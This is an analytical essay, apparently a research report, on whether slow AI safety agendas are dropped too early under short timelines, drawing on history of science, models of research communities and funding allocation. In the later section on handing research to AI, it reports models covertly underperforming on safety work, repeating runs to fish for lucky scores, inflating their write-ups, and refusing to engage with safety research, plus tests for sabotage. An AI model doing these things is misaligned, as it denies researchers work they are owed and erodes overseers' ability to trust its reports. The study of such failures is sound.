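Customers who left Lisp machines had good evidence for their decision, because they could see ordinary chips improving. They also lost little, since they could run Lisp on ordinary computers. Lisp machines had special circuits for garbage collection, the automatic freeing of memory that a program no longer needs. Many popular languages now do this in software.

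Specialised chips returned once ordinary chips stopped improving so quickly. But they were built for neural networks, so a company that had kept making Lisp machines until then would have gained nothing. Someone in 1985 could have correctly predicted that AI would one day need its own hardware and still have been wrong to keep investing in the kind that existed then.

A fairer history would start from a list of approaches compiled before anyone knew which would succeed. Olazaran mentions three conferences on self-organising systems, held in 1959, 1960 and 1962, whose papers are a good sample of the research of that time. Tracing every approach in those papers to the present, including neural networks and the approaches now forgotten, would show how often abandoned work turned out to be valuable.

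### Recovery without a deadline

These researchers changed direction because they doubted the old approach, couldn't get money for it or had found a better tool, not because they thought time was running out. A safety researcher who leaves a slow agenda because powerful AI might arrive by 2030 can still believe the agenda was sound. That should make it easier to return if forecasts shift to later dates, because nobody has to refute a judgment against the agenda like the one people read into *Perceptrons*. This helps less when people have also lost faith in the work itself, as MIRI's leaders had.

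The researchers in these cases also had plenty of time. Neural networks took nearly 20 years to become respectable again, and the alternatives to amyloid took about 30. A safety agenda dropped in 2025 and revived 20 years later would return in 2045, seven years after Ord's median and 15 years after Kokotajlo's March 2026 median. The delay set neural networks back, but a similar delay could make a safety agenda useless.

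Recovery also depended on results that outsiders could recognise and often wanted to buy. Neural networks won people over by labelling photographs more accurately than any other method could. Bettelheim and Owens cite an estimate that the next generation of Alzheimer's drugs could be worth up to $70 billion a year within a decade, which gives companies a strong reason to try neglected ideas. Safety research often lacks such visible results, because a theory of goals could be correct for years without anyone being able to show that it had prevented a disaster.

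Formal verification is the slow agenda most likely to recover without help from safety funders. It survived the 1979 attack on program proofs partly because chip makers needed it, much as neural network methods survived in telephone systems. Companies now have new reasons to pay for verified software. Ambitious interpretability also has some commercial appeal, because a company that understood its models could fix them more easily. Agent foundations has the least commercial appeal. If all safety researchers left it, philosophers and economists would still study rational choice, but they would have little reason to ask how a machine could rewrite itself without losing its original goals.

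## When does a research community abandon an idea too early?

A community can abandon an idea too early even if everyone who leaves makes a sensible choice. Historians can rarely tell whether this has happened, because nobody can rerun the past with a few more people working on the neglected idea. Philosophers of science have therefore built simple mathematical models of research communities to compare what researchers would do with what would work best.

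### Ten chemists and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all choose that method. But in Kitcher's story only model building could have found the answer, so the chemists still don't have it.

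They didn't need hindsight to do better. Kitcher gives each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it. In one version it rises quickly at first and then levels off:

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn)).

Here n is the number of people using the method, p is its chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how much each extra person helps. Kitcher doesn't give values for these, so suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.5, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. He assumes that at most one method will succeed, so their chances can be added.

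| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 71.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 81.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 82.6% |

The tenth chemist to use X-rays raises the chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points. That chemist would raise it by 12 points by being the first to build models, even though model building is only half as promising. The chemists asked which method was better when they should have asked where one more person would help most.

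Dividing the work makes less sense in a very small community. With only two chemists, both should use X-rays, but with three, one should build models.

Someone can reasonably work on an idea they think is probably wrong. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, whether or not their belief in it was reasonable.

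### Can ambition spread researchers out?

Kitcher's chemists would be much more likely to find the structure if they were selfish. Suppose that whoever finds it wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to models would have a 12% chance. Others would follow until seven use X-rays and three build models, at which point nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of success is then 81.5%, close to the best possible.

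The priority rule is the custom of giving the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that the rule spreads scientists efficiently across research programmes, especially when a second success would bring society little extra benefit. Romero objects in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) that this argument relies on findings being replicable, while the rule itself discourages scientists from replicating them. The objection seems particularly strong for safety research, where a second, independent check that a system is safe could be worth a lot.

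*Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) considers several ways far too many researchers could end up in one programme.

Some ideas also need a critical mass of researchers. In another version of Kitcher's model, the first few people on a method achieve little and the next few achieve a lot. Suppose there are 20 chemists, and each method needs six to reach its full potential. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 3% chance of winning the prize, but someone who left to build models alone would have only about 2%. Nobody moves, although the community's chance of success would rise from 60% to 90% if six people did. Kitcher's solution is for the head of a laboratory to move the whole team. In a team of six, each member's chance would rise from 3% to 5%.

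When a slow safety agenda has lost most of its people, each newcomer may be right not to join it alone, even if a group of them should join together.

Prizes also work less well when researchers don't know what everyone else is doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one. The projects had the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but the hard one needed more people. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, most of them correctly chose the hard project. When they could see the choices of only about an eighth of their colleagues or fewer, they all chose the easy one, because they didn't realise how many others were already working on it and overestimated how much they would contribute.

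AI safety researchers may also find it hard to tell how many people are working on an agenda, since published counts can differ widely. But the field is small, and people in it may know more about their colleagues than those counts suggest. Small communities can also make the opposite mistake. In another of Muldoon and Weisberg's tests, 50 scientists disagreed about how difficult the projects were, and too many chose the hard one.

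### When everyone sees the same early evidence

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but real researchers have to find out. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled how they might get it wrong in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007.

Imagine doctors choosing between an old drug, which they know cures half of their patients, and a new one, which may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor prescribes whichever drug they think is better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Doctors who go back to the old drug produce no more evidence about the new one. If they all go back, nobody will discover that the new drug is better, even if it is.

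A little bad luck can be enough to make a community abandon a good idea. Suppose that the new drug cures either 60% of patients or 40%, and that a doctor is 60% confident in the higher figure. The doctor then sees it cure four patients out of ten. That result is 2.25 times as likely if the true rate is 40%, so the doctor's confidence in the higher figure falls to 40% and the doctor returns to the old drug. But even if the new drug cures 60% of patients, it will cure four or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

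If all the doctors share their results, an unlucky run can lead everyone to abandon the new drug. If each doctor in a ring hears from only two neighbours, some will probably miss the bad news and keep using the drug. Their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better option, but took longer to do it.

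### Why did researchers drop the bacterial theory of ulcers?

Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1875, two bacteriologists suggested that bacteria caused ulcers, and other researchers soon began to blame stomach acid. In 1954, Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, reported that he had found no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. For about three decades afterward, most researchers concentrated on acid.

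A few people kept the bacterial theory going. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

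In Zollman's account, too many researchers read Palmer's study and believed it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145. Researchers writing in English had therefore largely dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer's study came out.

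Doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers for several reasons. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons had learned to treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid production. Many doctors also came to blame stress, partly because ulcers became so common among soldiers in the Second World War.

Zollman's mechanism could still be real, but its best example no longer supports it. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another case in which widely shared but misleading results led scientists to abandon a good theory. When a large study contradicts a theory, scientists usually argue about it, and the more people read the study, the more likely someone is to notice its flaws.

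Researchers may well have abandoned the bacterial theory too early, though. Šešelja and a colleague argued in earlier work that it was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because researchers already had reasonable answers to the main objections. For example, Palmer himself cited a 1940 study that had warned about the kind of stain he used.

The acid theory also had the advantage that antacids relieved patients' symptoms straight away, although the ulcers came back when people stopped taking them. An approach that produces useful results quickly can displace a slower one even when nobody is worried about a deadline.

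### How often does sharing less help?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of values. Zollman had compared success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each collected 1,000 results a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option had a success rate of 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525.

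Larger communities also gained little from sharing less, and they took much longer. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected communities found the better option 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Rings always found it but took 1,977 rounds. A community with a deadline would be foolish to accept that delay for a gain of less than one percentage point in reliability.

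Sharing results less therefore helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are hard to tell apart. These conditions seem much like those facing researchers who choose between slow safety agendas. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that it's unclear which real communities the model describes, and the resemblance isn't strong enough to justify keeping results secret.

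A research community could avoid abandoning an idea too early while still sharing all its data. Some researchers could keep investigating the idea after it starts to look worse, or the community could demand more evidence before dropping it. In Zollman's later version of the model, stubborn researchers made well-connected communities more reliable, but when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree. Researchers need to disagree long enough to test the alternatives, but most should eventually accept the result.

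### Adding a deadline

A deadline can make it right to stop exploring. Suppose researchers have N periods left, and their usual method produces 0.5 units of value per period. An untried method has a 0.3 chance of working, in which case it produces 1 unit every period. Otherwise it produces nothing. A single trial will reveal whether it works.

If the group keeps to its usual method, it gets 0.5N. If it tries the new one first, it gets 0.3 on average in the first period. After that it can use whichever method is better, which pays an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 a period. The gain from trying the new method is therefore

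0.3 + 0.65(N − 1) − 0.5N = 0.15(N − 1) − 0.2.

The group gains 0.10 by trying the new method with three periods left, but loses 0.05 with two left. The method is just as promising in both cases, but with two periods left there isn't enough time to benefit from finding out that it works. So a researcher who drops an untested idea because time is short may not be making a mistake.

If a group abandons a method too early, the mistake is more likely to be overconfidence about N, the number of periods left. Suppose the group thinks there is a 95% chance that it has two periods left and a 5% chance that it has ten. Trying the new method would lose 0.05 with two periods left and gain 1.15 with ten. The average gain is 0.95 × (−0.05) + 0.05 × 1.15 = 0.01, so the trial is just worth doing. A group that planned only for the most likely deadline would skip it. Forecasts of powerful AI usually give late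 arrival a probability well above 5%, as Kokotajlo's did in March 2026.

It is also risky for everyone to use the same estimate of N. Suppose ten groups have enough time for a trial, but each has an 80% chance of wrongly concluding that it doesn't. If they make their estimates independently, the chance that none of them runs the trial is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they all copy one forecast, it is 80%. Wrongly running the trial does much less harm here. If only two periods are left, a group that does so loses just 0.05, and one trial is enough to inform everyone.

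Zollman's worry about shared evidence may apply better to AI timelines than to research results. The November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on one METR report, and many safety researchers read the same few forecasters. Hiding the forecasts would be a bad solution, for the reasons Rosenstock and colleagues give. Ord's suggestion that people specialise in different horizons would work better.

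Slow agendas take much longer to test than this example allows. Suppose the trial takes five periods and yields nothing until it ends. If the whole community works on it, they give up 2.5 to gain an average of 0.15 in each later period, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least 22 periods remain when it starts. But if the trial is slow mainly because it needs serial time, a tenth of the community may be able to finish it in the same five periods. They would then give up only 0.25, and seven periods would be enough. A deadline that rules out moving the whole field to a slow agenda could still leave time for a few people to pursue it.

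### A test for premature abandonment

These models suggest a way to judge each departure. It was premature if, on the evidence available at the time,

added chance of success × chance of finishing in time × value of success

was greater than the value of what the same person would have done instead. The added chance depends on how many people remain, so the tenth person to leave an agenda may be making a mistake even if the first nine weren't.

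Suppose that in Kitcher's example of ten chemists, X-rays are a fast safety agenda and model building is a slow one that will be ready in January 2033. On Kokotajlo's March figures, the slow agenda has a 37% chance of being ready in time. Discounting it accordingly changes the best division of labour only from six people on the fast agenda and four on the slow one to seven and three. One person working alone on the slow agenda would still add the equivalent of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a tenth person on the fast one. The last person on the slow agenda should leave only if its chance of being ready in time is below about 2%.

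I chose the numbers in this example, and the conclusion depends on one person being able to achieve something alone. If the agenda needs six people and only two are left, they may be right to leave. The example also assumes that the benefit of adding people to the fast agenda levels off quickly, while real work on current models might usefully absorb many more people. Still, the example shows why short timelines alone are a weak reason for everyone to leave.

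The bacterial theory of ulcers was probably abandoned too early. Hardly anyone was working on it in the early 1950s, so one more researcher could have added a lot, and the work had no deadline.

Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious interpretability probably doesn't count as a research community abandoning an idea too early, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Goodfire were still working on the problem. MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team is harder to judge, because so few people worked on the subject that each departure mattered more. But if MIRI's leaders were right that alignment needs decades of work, even the last researcher would have added very little.

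## Can unfinished safety research be left for AI systems to complete?

The last researcher on a slow agenda adds very little if people have to finish the work themselves and would need decades to do it. But AI systems might become good at research before anyone builds the far more powerful systems that safety researchers worry about, and could then continue from where people stopped. Nesov argued in April 2025 that this possibility makes slow research worth doing even for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

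### What would an AI do with half a theory?

Nesov's argument is mostly about who decides what AI systems should work on once they can do alignment research. People can only ask for work that they understand well enough to describe. If researchers have defined some of the problems in agent foundations and recorded which approaches failed, they can tell an AI to carry on from there. Without that preparation, they would have to leave more of the choice to a system whose judgement they have little reason to trust yet.

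For this reason, Nesov defended even research that people couldn't make practical for decades, and thought progress in the last few months before AI takes over could matter. His main examples were agent foundations and decision theory. He thought work on control or language model interpretability was more likely to have short-term uses.

Charbel-Raphaël, who replied to the post, guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Suppose that unfinished work is worth a tenth of the finished research if an AI takes it over. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 figures, a project ready in January 2033 keeps 37% of its value, and adding a tenth of the other 63% raises this only to 43%. A 25-year project would be ready in time in about 10% of cases, and the same adjustment raises its value from 10% to 19%. To match an immediate project, it would need to be about five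 times as valuable if finished in time, rather than ten times. Nesov's argument therefore matters most for the slowest agendas. These figures overstate the value of a handover when AI arrives early, because there would be less work to hand over.

### Start now, or wait until the work is cheap?

Someone could accept Nesov's premise and draw the opposite conclusion. They could argue that if AI will soon do in a month what takes people years, people should put off slow research until then and do something urgent now.

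Suppose a theory needs ten years of human work, AI systems that can do the research arrive in three years, and people have to use the results one year after that. If people start now, the AI will have seven years' worth of work left and must go seven times as fast as they would, rather than ten times as fast if they wait. The early start decides whether the theory is finished in time only if the AI's speed falls between those two figures. An AI that works 100 times as fast would finish well within the year either way.

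Saving an AI labour is therefore a weak reason to begin early. Nesov's case depends on people contributing something that extra speed doesn't supply, such as a good choice of problem. One commenter on his post accordingly recommended delaying projects that are mostly engineering until engineering takes much less work. Category Labs, for example, could probably have avoided most of the work on its handwritten proof by waiting, but its blockchain would have run without the proof in the meantime.

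### Who would choose the agenda, and could they trust the results?

An AI company's systems will pursue agent foundations only if the company's leaders want them to, or if the leaders let an AI decide and it chooses to. The same commenter concluded that researchers on slow agendas should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, because AI systems may otherwise ignore it.

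Another commenter thought company leaders would hardly matter, because several companies have models of similar quality, and if even one keeps selling access, outside researchers can set the models to work on whatever they like. Others doubted that outside researchers would keep this access. A company whose models speed up its own research may keep most of its computing power for itself, and may stop selling its strongest models if customers could use them for cyberattacks. When progress is fast, a model that is 90 days old could also be much weaker than the newest one. Agent foundations would probably be affected least, because theorists don't need to train large models.

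Charbel-Raphaël mainly objected that if powerful AI is close, every hour researchers spend on theory is an hour they don't spend on current models or policy. The loss is modest while fewer than 20 people work on agent foundations, but it would be a strong objection to moving a large part of the field into it. He also doubted that the research was heading in the right direction. If agent foundations rests on confused ideas, giving it to an AI could entrench them, and it might be better to give the AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and how to check results. Finally, he suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it gives them a reason to continue.

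A harsher critic of the post wrote that the AI people want help from will itself be misaligned. People can use a proof assistant to catch a dishonest proof, but they have no comparable protection against a subtly bad definition of a goal. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether models sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four leading models act as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to engage with the research. More worryingly, SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes an OpenAI report that the model covertly underperformed on tasks presented as safety research.

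### What AI researchers could do in 2026

AI systems already do useful alignment research when people can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score.

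The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one test and neglecting another. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

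The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each one. The agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

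One result seems to count directly against Nesov's view. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so human direction didn't help.

However, all the agents had read a survey of earlier research, nearly all of it presumably human. In a trial on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it, though this compares only single runs. The agents benefited from published work, but a further day's thinking by one researcher added nothing detectable. They also followed the literature closely, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. That supports Nesov's belief that existing research steers AI researchers, and also Charbel-Raphaël's fear that bad research would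 steer them too. On two other faults, the agents switched to a different method when it scored better, but there is no such score for choosing between theories of agency.

AI systems do much worse when they have to produce a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one people published after the models' training data ended. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Adjusted for its slow speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated almost identical runs to get a lucky score, which Fable 5 privately described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and their write-ups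 made the results look better than they were.

Knowing the human method didn't fully solve the problem. Two newer models had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding it from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several discouraging experiments, even though the method works. Fable 5 didn't match the published paper's result even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. An unfinished agenda gives much vaguer guidance than a finished paper, so AI systems of this kind would probably struggle to complete such an agenda.

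AI agents also gave up too early in a test of open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and scored them two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

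The agents had no trouble with the engineering, and they proposed directions closely resembling those the human authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half their budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later identified, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made nearly all the same mistakes.

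It isn't clear that AI can choose well between projects either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test includes only pairs where the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and the researchers felt strongly confident. Another researcher's scores would pick the same winner an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked that winner 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

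These scores measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

This evidence comes from the models of 2026, while Nesov's argument is about later ones. Owen and Bye note that recent models would do far better on their test than those of a year earlier. But greater general ability hasn't yet removed the weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The danger for Nesov's plan is that AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe while it is still a poor judge of open-ended research.

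### What should people leave behind?

In these tests, the agents rarely lacked ideas to try. They had more difficulty telling whether an idea had really failed and whether a result was good enough. This suggests that the most useful thing people can leave an AI is a way to recognise success, which means clear definitions, test cases and examples of plausible answers that turned out to be wrong. One commenter on Nesov's post similarly concluded that the priorities should be a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work.

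Formal verification is the best candidate for AI systems to complete, because AI can already write the proofs and a proof assistant can check them. People would still have to write the specification. For a power grid, engineers could collect the dangerous states that early drafts of a safety rule accidentally allowed, and any rule that an AI later proposed would have to exclude them. This list would be useful long before the specification was complete.

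Ambitious interpretability has scores that an AI could try to improve, such as how few parts of a network are enough to explain a behaviour. But these scores can be misleading, as DeepMind's team found with sparse autoencoders, and agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study would only have improved the scores faster without fixing this problem. Before handing this agenda over to AI systems, people need to find scores that improve only when understanding improves.

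Agent foundations has the furthest to go, and a few years of human work might make the most difference there. An AI that can solve famous open problems in mathematics should be able to prove theorems about agency once someone has stated the right ones, but deciding which definition of a goal captures what people care about is more like the open-ended research that went badly. The evidence is indirect, since Baig and colleagues used only proposals for empirical research, and nobody in these studies asked a model to do alignment theory.

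The handover also needs people who can judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues turned to the original authors because those authors had spent months on the same questions and could see what was wrong. If the last researchers leave agent foundations, an AI could continue their papers incorrectly and there might be nobody left to notice.

### Does AI labour remove the need for serial time?

AI could provide a slow agenda with thousands of extra researchers, but extra researchers don't shorten steps that have to happen in order. Faster ones do, if the steps consist of thinking. Suppose an agenda contains T years of thinking and E years of waiting for experiments or for events in the world, all in sequence. If an AI thinks k times as fast as people, the sequence takes

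T/k + E years.

If AI speeds up thinking tenfold (k = 10), three years of pure thought would take less than four months. If one of those three years is spent waiting, the total would be 1.2 years, and no increase in thinking speed could bring it below one year. A 25-year chain like those in Soares's model would take two and a half years if it were all thought.

Agent foundations could gain a great deal from fast AI, because theoretical work involves little waiting. Guaranteed safe AI could gain less, because a world model of how patients respond to a drug needs data from patients, which take time to collect. A commenter on Nesov's post made the same point about research on ageing, which some people think can wait for AI. Much of that research consists of recording very slow changes, and an AI will be able to use only the records that someone began early enough.

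In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, examines the same limits for AI research in general. Trammell points out that some calculations in training an AI model must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

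The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell calls methods for this "parallelization technology" and expects them to improve greatly when AI replaces human researchers, since copies of a model can share everything they know without years of training. One such method is the shared record that helped Claude agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

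Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared mistakes are a particular problem for an agenda that still lacks the right concepts, because a thousand copies could all accept the same wrong definition. People who have worked on a problem separately from AI may be valuable simply because they make different mistakes.

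The same limits apply to research that makes AI more powerful. In Trammell's model, automating research leads to an ever-faster explosion of progress only if parallelization technology also improves quickly enough. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, and in the most restrictive case growth speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. The slower cases would leave more calendar time for safety research after AI can help with it.

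AI systems may help safety researchers less than they help the people who build the models. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback is harder to get. Their agents learned from half-hour training runs, but more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them.

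## How can funders hedge against being wrong about timing?

Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so funders have to divide their money between research that helps if it comes soon and research that helps only if it comes later. The right division depends on the forecast and on how quickly extra money stops being useful, which is harder to find out.

### How much should slow research get?

Suppose a funder splits a budget between a fast agenda, which is almost certain to be ready in time, and a slow one, which has a chance q of being ready. Success would be worth the same in either case. Returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, so doubling an agenda's money always adds the same amount of value. If s is the share of the budget that goes to slow work, the funder wants to make this as large as possible:

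ln(1 − s) + q × ln(s).

At the best split, moving another pound in either direction gains nothing. That happens when 1/(1 − s) = q/s, which gives

s = q/(1 + q).

On Kokotajlo's March figures, a project ready in January 2033 has a 37% chance of being in time, so slow work should get 0.37/1.37, or 27% of the budget. Ord's broader forecast implies a chance of about 70%, which raises the share to 41%. The share changes proportionally less than the forecast does, so halving the 37% would reduce it only to 16%.

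If returns are instead constant, so that the millionth pound does as much good as the first, slow work should get nothing. Each pound spent on it does 37% as much good as a pound spent on fast work. Slow work would still get nothing if its chance of being ready were 95%.

Real returns probably fall somewhere between these cases. If spending x on an agenda produces results in proportion to x^η, where η is between 0 and 1, the ratio of slow to fast spending should be q^(1/(1−η)). The table shows what this means for the slow share:

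| Returns | Effect of doubling the money | Slow share if q is 37% | Slow share if q is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Adds a fixed amount | 27% | 41% |
| η = 0.1 | 1.07 times the results | 25% | 40% |
| η = 0.3 | 1.23 times | 19% | 38% |
| η = 0.6 | 1.52 times | 8% | 29% |
| η = 0.9 | 1.87 times | Almost nothing | 3% |
| Constant (η = 1) | Twice the results | Nothing | Nothing |

There is very little evidence about which row is right. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) puts η at 0.3 for AI safety research, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.6. This was a guess by Cook, who spent at least five minutes on each of the model's inputs and "sometimes no more". The figure also describes the field as a whole, and η may differ between an agenda with ten researchers and one with several hundred.

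Funders could use their own records to learn how quickly returns fall as they fund more projects. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for its first round of alignment grants, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Following all 101 for a few years would help show whether the 41 it didn't fund were nearly as good as the weakest projects it did. If they were, returns were falling slowly.

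Funding some slow work matters much more than choosing the exact share. If η is 0.3 and slow work has a 37% chance of being ready, the best share to spend on it is 19%, which produces 16% more value than spending everything on fast work. A share of just 5% produces 14% more, which is over four fifths of the benefit for about a quarter of the spending on slow work.

This works because, under the formula, the first pounds spent on an agenda are the most productive. But if an agenda needs six people before it achieves anything, money for only two may be wasted, so the funder should pay for six or none.

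### Should funders save money for later?

Another way to hedge is to keep money back. Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder with about $4 billion, who decides each year how much to spend on research and on gaining influence over AI developers. On their best guesses, the stock of research, R, changes at the rate

x^0.3 − 0.03R,

where x is the yearly spending on research and the second term means that 3% of existing research goes out of date each year. The chance that AGI goes well rises with research and influence along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model looks for the spending plan with the best overall chance of success, given the probability that AGI arrives in each year.

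Under the best plans, funders would spend 5% to 35% of the money each year during the 2020s, while the field was actually spending 3% at most. The highest rate assumed that AGI would probably arrive around 2030 and that making it safe was hard. If safety was equally hard but the median arrival date was 2050, the rate fell to roughly 5%.

Besides timelines, the answer depended heavily on the S-shaped curve. A rich funder should spend quickly to reach the steep part, while a poorer one may do better to save until it can afford to reach it. In the model, saving for a late arrival was occasionally the better choice even when AGI was likely to come soon. This happened only when the problem was very hard and a few decades of preparation could still make a big difference, much as in Soares's argument for 25-year projects.

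In the model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, spending peaked after the most likely date for AGI. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. Spending peaked late because savings grew faster than the chance of a later arrival shrank. Cook assumed that savings would grow by 20% a year, falling gradually to 8.5%, which proved too optimistic. About $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as the effective altruism community's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the post was published. Funders who save in case AGI arrives late therefore risk losing the money before they can spend it.

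The model can't show how to divide money between fast and slow research, because it treats all research as one stock that grows as soon as someone pays for it. It also leaves out research that other people fund, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model, which sets spending only once a decade to keep the calculation manageable. This is too coarse for choosing between two-year and six-year projects.

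Saving is a poor hedge for slow research, because money held until 2032 can't make up for the lost years. Coefficient Giving similarly argues in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

### What did funders pay for in 2025 and 2026?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

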